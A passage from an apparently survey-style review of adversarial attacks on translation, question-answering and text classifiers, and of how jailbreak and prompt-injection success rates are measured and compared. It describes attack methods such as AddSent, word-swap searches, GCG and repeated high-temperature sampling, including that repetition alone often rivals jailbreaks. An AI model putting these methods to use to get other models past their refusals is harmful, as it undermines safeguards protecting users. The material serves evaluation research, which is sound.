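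Their results still differ. On French text with keyboard slips, BLEU fell by 81% in the first paper, from 42.54 to 8.26, and by 68% in the second, from 37.54 to 12.12. Each team trained its own copy of the network. The name of the corpus doesn't specify which sentences to test on, and the teams divided the talks differently. Belinkov and Bisk tested on about 800 French sentences, and Ebrahimi and colleagues on about 1,100.

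Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that a drop in BLEU is a poor way to compare attacks on systems this brittle. When they made one change to every word, choosing the changes at random did almost as much damage as choosing them with the gradient. For swapped letters in German, random choice did slightly more damage, leaving a BLEU score of 4.74 compared with 4.94 for the gradient. They proposed two attacks with more specific goals. A "controlled" attack removes a chosen word from the translation, and a "targeted" attack replaces it with another. In one targeted attack, the German word for psychotherapist became "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath".

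These goals bring back a success rate, but they need a threshold. An attack that garbles the whole sentence also removes the chosen word, so Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a success only if the rest of the translation survived:

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

T is the original translation and T_adv is the translation of the attacked sentence. T_p is the perfect result for the attacker, which is the original translation with only the chosen word removed or replaced. The fraction is 1 when the attack does as well as that perfect result, and α is the lowest fraction that counts as a success. The three examples printed with their fractions score 0.52, 0.70 and 1.00, so all three are successes if α is 0.5, but only one is if α is 0.75.

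The choice of replacement word matters even more. In the main targeted tests, the attacker had to force in the word the model ranked second most likely at that point. When the attacker had to use the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

Ebrahimi and colleagues set one constraint to exclude changes that alter the meaning. Changing one letter in the German "Nacht" (night) gives "nackt" (naked), and a system that then writes "nude" has translated correctly. They therefore allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary. This works for misspellings, but an attack that swaps real words needs another rule.

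#### Swapping whole words

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, did swap real words, but they used different corpora and language pairs from the TED papers. For Chinese to English, they trained on 1.2 million sentence pairs from the LDC corpus and tested on the NIST sets. For English to German, they used the 4.5 million pairs of WMT'14. They mainly wanted to build a better translation system, and used the gradient to find damaging word swaps during training. Much of their evidence is a gain on unaltered text. On English to German, for example, their model scored 28.34 BLEU, against 27.30 for the standard model of the same size.

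They tested robustness separately by replacing random words in the Chinese sentences with related ones. They made 100 altered versions of each sentence and kept the one that a language model rated best. They then scored the translations against both the human reference and the system's own translation of the unaltered sentence. The figures below are for the standard model.

| Share of words replaced | BLEU against the human translation | BLEU against the model's own earlier output |
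|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.59 | 100 |
| 5% | 41.54 | 77.08 |
| 10% | 38.84 | 62.00 |
| 15% | 35.71 | 52.50 |

With 15% of the words replaced, the model loses a fifth of its score on the first measure and almost half on the second. The first measures the quality that remains, and the second measures how much the output changed, including changes that made it no worse. The paper's own system did better on both, so the choice of measure does not affect its conclusion, but the choice would matter a great deal to someone who copied one column into a table of results from several papers.

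Neither measure allows for the possibility that the correct translation has changed. The paper's opening example replaces the Chinese word for "he" with the word for "she", and the resulting translation is garbled. But even a perfect system would lose BLEU points here, because it would correctly change "he" to "she" in English.

### Keeping the meaning in one language and destroying it in the other

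*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an attack on a translation system should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation, and that the score should reflect both.

They first measure how similar the attacked source sentence is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call this s_src. They then measure how much worse the translation has become:

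d_tgt = (s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)) / s(y, y_M)

Here y is the human reference translation, y_M is the model's translation of the original sentence, and ŷ_M is its translation of the attacked one. The function s measures the similarity of two texts. If the attacked translation scores as well as the ordinary one or better, d_tgt is 0. Dividing by the ordinary score turns the loss into a share, so that French, which the models translate well, can be compared with Czech. An attack succeeds if

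s_src + d_tgt > 1

or, put another way, if the translation has lost more than the attacker took out of the source.

Suppose the translation scores 0.60 against the reference before the attack and 0.30 after it. The score has halved, so d_tgt is 0.5. If the attacker only misspelled a word and the source similarity is 0.8, the total is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If the attacker rewrote much of the sentence and the similarity is 0.4, the total is 0.9 and the attack fails, although the translation is equally bad in both cases.

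Michel and colleagues used this rule to compare three attacks on the TED talks, each of which could change up to three words. The first could substitute any word at all, and turned "Pourquoi faire cela?" (why do this?) into "construisant faire cela?", which begins with "building". The second had to choose from the ten words closest to the original in the model's own embedding. The third could only misspell, as in "Puorquoi". These are the averages for one of their French-to-English systems, a word-based LSTM:

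| Attack | Source similarity | Loss in the translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspelling | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The attack that could use any word is the strongest when only damage to the translation is measured. Misspelling is the strongest by the full criterion, and is the only attack whose average on it exceeds 1. The model, the sentences and the number of changes were the same in both rankings, so the difference in order comes from the criterion.

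The result still depends on how one measures similarity. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5 and checked which automatic measure agreed best with the ratings. For French, the correlation was 0.586 for chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and 0.415 for BLEU, so they used chrF. But chrF may favour misspellings, because a word with two swapped letters keeps most of its characters while a good synonym may keep none. Michel and colleagues checked this with METEOR, which accounts for synonyms. The nearest-word attack scored higher than misspelling on preserving the source for Czech and German, but not for French.

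One of the paper's examples shows that chrF can also miss a loss of meaning. The attack misspelled two words in a French sentence meaning "It was in July 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The translation lost the month, but its chrF score did not fall, partly because the reference translation happens to begin with "This is".

Michel and colleagues suggest that other tasks could use the same framework, but that classification would need a different threshold. A flipped label counts as a total loss, so d_tgt is 1. The sum of d_tgt and source similarity then exceeds 1 whenever the similarity is above zero, so even an attack that rewrote most of a review would pass.

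### Question answering

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles in which the answer is always a stretch of text from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

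P is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system gives "Elway", P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the scale that papers use.

Jia and Liang left the question and the original paragraph unchanged and added one sentence at the end. One paragraph in SQuAD describes how the quarterback John Elway won a Super Bowl at 38. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

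Their main attack, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

1. It changes key words in the question so that the new sentence can't answer it. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
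4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

The attack then tries every approved version on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version is approved, the paragraph stays unchanged and the question still counts towards the average.

A synonym attack on a classifier keeps the meaning of the text and succeeds if the model's prediction changes anyway, whereas AddSent adds a sentence with a different meaning and succeeds if the model misses the difference. Jia and Liang call the first weakness oversensitivity and the second overstability. Rules on synonyms or on the share of words changed don't apply to AddSent, which instead requires that the added sentence not answer the question.

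On 1,000 questions, AddSent reduced the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. The best model on unaltered paragraphs, which combined several copies of ReasoNet, fell from 81.1 to 39.4, while a single copy of Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6.

Scores depend heavily on whether the attack may choose among the approved sentences. A variant called AddOneSent picks one at random without consulting the model, and under it the sixteen models average 46.6 F1, ten points higher than under AddSent. Human F1 differs by a similar amount, at 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent, compared with 92.6 on the original paragraphs. Jia and Liang explain that AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of a question, which gives it more chances to catch the mistakes people sometimes make even on unaltered text. They consider the comparison between people and models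 more meaningful under AddOneSent.

A third attack, AddAny, does not require the added text to be grammatical. It adds ten words, chosen one at a time from common words and words in the question, to make the model as wrong as possible. Average F1 across the four models tested fell to 6.7, or to 46.1 when the attack could use only common words. AddAny may query the model thousands of times for one question and needs the model's probabilities for every possible answer, so it assumes a different level of access from AddSent.

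#### Multiple choice

Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted AddAny to MovieQA, which has 14,944 questions about 408 films. Each question comes with a plot summary and five possible answers. The score is accuracy, and guessing gives 20%. On SQuAD a wrong answer usually scores close to zero and there is no comparable guessing rate, so an F1 of 20 on SQuAD is not equivalent to an accuracy of 20% on MovieQA.

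In multiple-choice question answering, the attacker can also use words from the wrong answers. Using only common words, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.87% to 73.38%. Adding words from the question lowered it to 57.39%, and adding words from the wrong answers lowered it to 13.61%, which is below chance. The strongest attack reduced an LSTM version's accuracy from 81.11% to 23.22%. To save computing time, Blohm and colleagues used only 200 questions and two rounds of search, whereas the attack on SQuAD used 1,000 questions and at least six rounds for most unsuccessful searches. More search might have lowered the scores further.

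Their other attacks on the same models gave very different results. Replacing common words with hand-picked synonyms changed a quarter of the questions and lowered the accuracy of their combined models by less than one point. Deleting the plot sentence that a model weighted most heavily lowered accuracy to about 32%, but that deletion often removes the information needed for the answer. One of the researchers tried 20 questions with the answer sentence removed and got 55% right, so part of the models' drop comes from missing information that any reader would need.

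Later work also changed the SQuAD test, so a score applies only to the version it was measured on. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes two successors. AddSent-Diverse varies the added sentences so that models can't learn to recognise them by superficial clues, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. Varying the sentences made sense because, as Blohm and colleagues recount, training on attacked paragraphs had made models more robust to the added text, but they failed almost as badly as before when that text was moved from the end of the paragraph to the beginning.

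All the victim models in these translation and question-answering papers date from 2019 or earlier, and none is a large language model of the kind people now use for both tasks. The scores help show how the tests differ, but they are a poor guide to how robust current systems are.

### The four tasks side by side

| Task | Datasets | What the attacker changes | What must stay the same | Usual score | Why it does not carry over |
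|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | IMDB, Yelp, AG News, MR, SST-2, Enron Spam | characters or words anywhere in the text | the correct label | share of predicted labels changed | depends on text length, the number of labels and, for filters, the direction of the change |
| Inference | SNLI, MultiNLI | usually one or two words of the hypothesis | the relation between the two sentences | share of predicted labels changed | a fair synonym can change the correct label, and some attacks must reach a particular one |
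| Translation | TED talks (IWSLT 2016), LDC and NIST, WMT'14 | characters or words of the source sentence | the meaning of the source sentence | drop in BLEU or chrF, or share of words forced in or out | there is no label, and success needs a threshold that each paper sets |
| Question answering | SQuAD, MovieQA | usually a sentence added to the paragraph or plot | the correct answer to the question | F1 on SQuAD, accuracy on MovieQA | F1 gives partial credit, while guessing earns 20% on MovieQA |

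## When two attack success rates can be compared

Two papers can use the same dataset and still report attack success rates that measure different things. Part of the difference is arithmetic, which readers can sometimes correct if they have the underlying counts. The rest comes from what each team chose to measure, and is much harder to correct.

### What goes in the denominator

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly before an attack and 200 after it. The attack has turned 700 right answers into wrong ones. Dividing 700 by the 900 texts the model first got right gives a success rate of 77.8%, and dividing by all 1,000 gives 70%. An author who also counts the 100 texts the model got wrong from the start can report an error rate of 80%.

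The choice can also change which of two models looks more robust. Here is the same model beside a second invented one that was less accurate to begin with:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack, of 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Right after the attack | 200 | 180 |
| Flipped, as a share of those right before | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Flipped, as a share of all texts | 70% | 52% |
| Error rate after the attack | 80% | 82% |

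Model B does better on both measures of flipped answers, partly because it had fewer correct answers to lose, but it makes more errors under attack. A reader can convert between these figures if the paper reports the clean accuracy and which texts it counted. Many comparisons go wrong because the paper leaves out one of these.

In tests of language models, an author can also choose whether to report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved at least once. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Opus 5. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. In one test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning switched on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt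 succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios, or 57.5%.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can also rank two systems differently. In a test on 14 computer-use scenarios, 7.14% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and 6.21% without it. But at least one attempt succeeded in seven scenarios with reasoning and in nine without it.

### The size of the search space

If each of W words has K substitutes, there are (K + 1)^W − 1 possible changed texts, a number that rises steeply with K. For ten words, five substitutes each give about 60 million texts, and fifty each give about 1.2 × 10^17, roughly two billion times as many.

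Suppose a search could try all of them. Loosening a constraint adds texts to the search space and takes none away, so

S_strict(x) ⊆ S_loose(x)

Any text that the strict rules allow is also allowed under the loose rules. If an exhaustive search finds a text that fools the victim model under the strict rules, it will also find one under the loose rules, so loosening the rules can't lower its success rate.

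Real searches are not exhaustive, so this guarantee does not cover them. Suppose a greedy search attacks a positive review that the model labels with 90% confidence. Under strict rules, the only substitute for the first word lowers the confidence to 60%, and swapping the second word then lowers it to 45%, which flips the label. Looser rules allow another substitute for the first word, which lowers the confidence to 55%. The greedy search chooses it because it lowers the confidence more, but swapping the second word then lowers the confidence only to 52%, and the attack fails. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives the general reason, which is that the effects of word swaps are almost never submodular. The gain from a swap does not reliably shrink as others are added, and two swaps may work together when neither does much alone.

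A query budget can have the same effect. A TextFooler-style attack limited to 100 queries on a ten-word text uses 11 of them to rank the words. The remaining 89 are enough to test every substitute if each word has five, but only enough for one word and most of another if each has 50.

Looser constraints usually help the attacker, and Morris and colleagues traced TextFooler's lead over GeneticAttack to its looser constraints. A fair test of a new search method therefore has to run it in the same search space as the old one. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2019 attack whose inventors claimed it beat GeneticAttack, although it lacked GeneticAttack's constraint to preserve the meaning of the text.

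Search methods that share a search space can still be hard to compare if that space is too large or too small. With no constraints, every search method in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) came close to 100% success, so their success rates could not be used to rank them. The search space for a very short text may be so small that it contains no changed version that fools the model. Every method then fails on that text, and including many such texts makes good and bad searches look alike.

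### Repeated attempts

If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

One paper could therefore report 5% and another 92% for the same attack on the same model.

This calculation assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. If one request in ten has a 50% chance of success per try and the other nine have none, the average is still 5% per try, but 50 tries will succeed on only about 10% of the requests. Real results tend to fall between these extremes. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports that strong prompt injections in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an equal and independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures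 would have been 38% and 99%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how the rate should grow when targets differ. They gave each harmful request its own chance of success and described the spread of these chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is then approximately

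1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When many requests have a chance close to zero, α is small and the rate climbs slowly. If α is 0.4, for instance, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% as many requests unbroken.

Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can therefore depend on how many attempts each is allowed per request. Feng and colleagues ran several attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, did better than randomly altering letters and capitals. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

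Readers also can't safely use the simple formula to extrapolate from a small test. Feng and colleagues measured each request's success rate over 100 attempts and used the formula to predict the result of 1,000. The predictions missed by 12 points on average, compared with 1.7 for their own method. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, the formula predicts that further attempts will fail too. But a request with a true success rate of 1 in 500 will usually produce no successes in 100 attempts, and it has about an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

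### Sampling error

Even if two teams follow identical rules, they will get different rates on different samples of texts. For n independent texts and a true success rate p, about 95% of samples give a rate within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 texts and about 3 points with 1,000. The difference between two rates from separate samples has a larger margin than either rate alone, about 14 points with 100 texts each and 4.4 with 1,000 each. The 81.5% success rate in TextAttack's small run came from 157 texts, so its margin is about 6 points.

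Running both attacks on the same texts can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose one attack succeeds on 530 of 1,000 texts and the other on 500. If the attacks were run on separate samples, the 3-point gap is within the margin of error. But if they were run on the same texts and their results differed on only 50, with only the first attack succeeding on 40 of those and only the second on 10, the margin of error on the gap falls to about 1.4 points. Few papers can make this comparison with a rival's published result, because it requires knowing which texts the rival attacked and the outcome for each.

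The formula is also valid only for independent texts, and repeated attempts on one target are not independent. Anthropic's computer-use test consisted of 2,800 attempts on 14 scenarios. The success rate against Opus 5 without extended reasoning was 0.39%, and it rose to 0.43% with an additional safeguard. Anthropic treats the increase, which came from one extra successful attempt, as noise. All the successes in each configuration came from one scenario, so thousands more attempts on the same 14 would reveal little about how the model would do on others.

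### What a success rate estimates

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not make two rates comparable if they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published comparisons are between rates that do measure different things. The paper is about jailbreaks, attacks that get a language model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse, but most of its reasoning also applies to attacks on classifiers.

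They start with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These rates describe only the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment superior is also a claim about other patients, so it needs a statistical test. It also assumes that survival is a good measure of superiority, which it may not be if side effects or cost matter. And if the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the results would not have supported the conclusion, however large the sample.

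An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of something beyond the attacks that a team happened to run. Chouldechova and colleagues define that quantity, the attack success probability, by three things:

- the success criteria, which state what counts as bad behaviour by the system
- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of things attackers might want, from which the test requests are supposed to come
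- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and number of attempts

For a synonym attack on film reviews, the criteria would be that the classifier gives the wrong label and that the review's meaning has not changed. The goal would be to flip the labels of the kinds of review the classifier is meant to handle. The conditions would include the constraints on the attack and its query budget.

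Two success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, are not. Measurement validity means that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to measure. Using the same procedure for both rates does not guarantee either requirement. If developers train a new version of a model on a test's contents, for example, rerunning the test no longer measures the same thing. In an earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), Chouldechova and colleagues wrote that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later version instead gives conditions under which a comparison is sound.

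### One response against the best of 392

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and others of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG runs 500 optimisation steps on a string of characters added to the harmful request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Huang and others reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation, their own attack, was more effective.

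For GCG, they generated one response to each request, using the final string GCG produced. For their own method, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If a request has just a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 chances, using 392 of the strings it produced along the way.

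To see how much of the advantage came from repetition, they sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every one of the 49 settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed around 20% in every setting except the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance from almost zero to a small one on others, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may matter more for some models than for others.

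Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether jailbreaks succeed more often than repeating the unaltered request. Chu and others had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, counting a success if any of roughly 50 attempts worked. Their baseline, the harmful request with no jailbreak, got only one attempt and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most were below 60%.

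Readers often can't detect such mismatches because papers also name their measures inconsistently. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompt templates works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each work on 40% of the requests and never on the same ones, the first definition gives 80% and the second gives 40%.

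### The wrong requests or the wrong verdicts

Even a coherent comparison can rest on bad measurements. Chu and others intended their 160 test requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which Chouldechova and colleagues think no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Among the ten requests in the political activities category, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. A high success rate on such requests may only mean that the model answered harmless questions.

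Success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has matched the categories for how hard it is to get the requests answered. A model might fail more often on adult content than on hate speech because it is less safe there, or because the adult-content requests were easier to get answered. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests come from what real users ask, since the rates then describe how often each problem arises in use.

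Errors by the judge can create a difference where none exists. If a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is now the true attack success probability. Take two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. On one, the judge catches 76% of real successes and miscounts 16% of failures, so it reports 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and miscounts 30%, and it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy gives no warning of the 14-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target system and each attack.

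The same formula applies to attacks on classifiers, where the judge is usually a rule that counts any changed label as a success. This rule produces a false positive whenever the new label is correct for the altered text, as when an attack changes "kid" to "girl" and the inference model correctly stops predicting entailment. An attack with loose constraints will probably produce more of these false positives than a strict one, so they inflate the two success rates by different amounts.

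### When an imperfect comparison still informs

Chouldechova and colleagues present their two requirements as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and they also call conceptual coherence necessary. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because a reader can still learn something from a comparison that falls short of either requirement.

They themselves compare an 83% success rate for repeated requests with 88% for the best jailbreak, though the two figures came from different judges and they say the figures can't be compared directly. Because they expect the judges to largely agree, they still take the result as a sign that sophisticated jailbreaks may do little better than repeating the request. The comparison is a reasonable challenge to the original claim but weaker support for ranking the two attacks, since a judge may have misread some of the disordered text that models tend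 to produce at a temperature as high as 2.0.

Which comparisons are coherent also depends on the question, and a fair test doesn't always need equal numbers of attempts. Someone who wants to know which attack succeeds more often with the same amount of computation could fairly compare Generation Exploitation's 392 responses with GCG's 500 optimisation steps. But the figures of 89% and 31% can't be used for that comparison either, because neither is a success rate per unit of computation.

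Two attack success rates measured under different conditions can still show which model did better if the differences favour the model that did worse. On a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. More attempts can only help the attacker, so giving both models the same number would widen the gap. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, whereas its rivals' public services may have had some. Both differences would favour GPT 5.6 Sol, but Opus 5 still did better against this set of attacks. Anthropic marks Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because the competition that produced the attacks had used that model as a target, which could have made it look worse than it is.

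Likewise, if a word-swap attack with stricter constraints and a smaller query budget succeeds more often than a less restricted one on the same texts and victim model, its search is probably better. The unequal rules make the result more convincing because they favour the other attack.

A mismatch that affects both rates in the same direction is harder to interpret. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied how many times in a row a judge had to call a response harmful before it counted as a success. Raising this number from one to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The attacks stayed in the same order, with PAIR first, then TAP, then Best-of-N. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine their prompts, while Best-of-N tries random variations. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rankings, unlike absolute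 rates, are reliable whatever the threshold.

Their test set had only ten prompts, too few to support so general a rule. Random changes overtook ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt, which shows that a change in protocol can change rankings. The two results don't contradict each other, since stricter verdicts and extra attempts are different changes. But a reader with one published figure for each attack can't tell whether the attacks would rank in the same order under other rules.

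## Attacks rerun under the same conditions

Since 2020, several teams have rerun published attacks under the same conditions, mostly by separating the attacks into components and recombining them. In most of their experiments, the constraints affected the success rate far more than the search method did, even though new attack papers usually present the search method as their contribution.

### TextFooler against the genetic attack

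TextFooler had higher published success rates than GeneticAttack, but also looser constraints. For example, it accepted a substitute with a similarity of 0.5 to the original word, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods with TextFooler's constraints, on 1,000 texts from MR with BERT as the victim model. They then ran both again with their own, much stricter constraints.

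| Constraints | Measure | TextFooler's greedy search | GeneticAttack's genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | success rate | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TextFooler's | average queries | 77 | 3,226 |
| Stricter | success rate | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Stricter | average queries | 27 | 4,432 |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's search, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. The genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and over 160 times as many under the stricter ones. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80.

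### Letting human ratings set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues based the stricter constraints on human ratings. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare original and altered texts side by side and rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). GeneticAttack scored lower despite its stricter threshold for words, possibly because it doesn't check the similarity of whole sentences.

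The wording of the question put to human raters matters. Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are, but Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

To set new thresholds, the researchers first had workers judge pairs of single words, and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Keeping that minimum fixed, they generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where the workers on average agreed that the texts kept their meaning. They also rejected any change that introduced an error detectable by LanguageTool, a grammar checker. The 0.98 threshold can't be compared directly with TextFooler's sentence threshold, because the researchers measured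 similarity with a different model.

The resulting attack keeps TextFooler's search method. The table gives its success rate against BERT on five datasets, before and after Morris and colleagues removed one of the three constraints.

| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter constraints | Without the word threshold | Without the sentence threshold | Without the grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
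| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in success rate on every dataset. On IMDB, removing it brought the success rate back to roughly TextFooler's level, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. Among the three review datasets, the success rate without the word threshold was higher where the texts were longer. One likely reason is that swapping a single word barely changes the overall representation of a 200-word review, so the altered review still passes the sentence threshold.

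The grammar check adds less than two points anywhere, but removing one constraint at a time measures only what that constraint excludes beyond the other two. The check would probably matter more if the word threshold were loose, since LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

The 86.6% success rate for TextFooler on MR is lower than the 91.1% in the search comparison, although the attack, dataset and type of model are the same. The accuracies Jin and colleagues published, 86.0% before the attack and 11.5% after it, also give 86.6%, so the figure probably comes from their results. If so, repeating TextFooler changed its score by 4.5 points, slightly more than switching to the genetic search did.

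The stricter constraints improved the texts. The average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. When asked whether an MR text was real or computer-altered, workers were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's texts and 58.8% with the new ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These thresholds were set by averaging the answers of workers who often disagreed. On the original attacks' texts, only about five of ten workers chose the most common of the five answers, and at the 0.98 threshold the figure was 5.6. A different group of workers or a different required average could have changed the threshold and the success rate.

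Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the altered texts must keep their meaning and grammar. That conclusion applies only to attackers who need both. Morris and colleagues describe someone distributing an illegal PDF, whose readers know the document has been altered and don't mind as long as they can understand it. A spammer may not care about grammar either. For such attackers, the 5.3% on Yelp probably understates the risk.

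### The same searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more search methods and search spaces. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 500 texts for MR and 1,000 for each of the others. Their search methods fall into five groups:

- Greedy search tries every allowed substitute for every word, keeps the single best change and starts again from the new text.
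- Beam search does the same but keeps the best four or eight versions at each step.
- Ranked greedy search goes through the words once in order of importance, as TextFooler does. A variant called PWWS also considers how much the best substitute for each word would lower the model's confidence. Yoo and colleagues added a random order as a control.
- Genetic search keeps a population of 60 altered texts, and changes and recombines them for up to 20 rounds.
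- Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, but steers each towards the best version found so far for that text and for the whole group.

The three search spaces took substitutes from different sources, but all required a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word. The first used the same kind of word embedding as TextFooler. It required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares sentences using BERT's representations of their words. The second used HowNet, a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and kept only the BERTScore threshold. The third used WordNet, a dictionary-like database of related words, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 on the Universal Sentence Encoder.

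These are the success rates on MR for seven of the search methods:

| Search method | BERT, embedding | BERT, HowNet | BERT, WordNet | LSTM, embedding | LSTM, HowNet | LSTM, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 34.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 36.2% | 80.2% | 72.0% |
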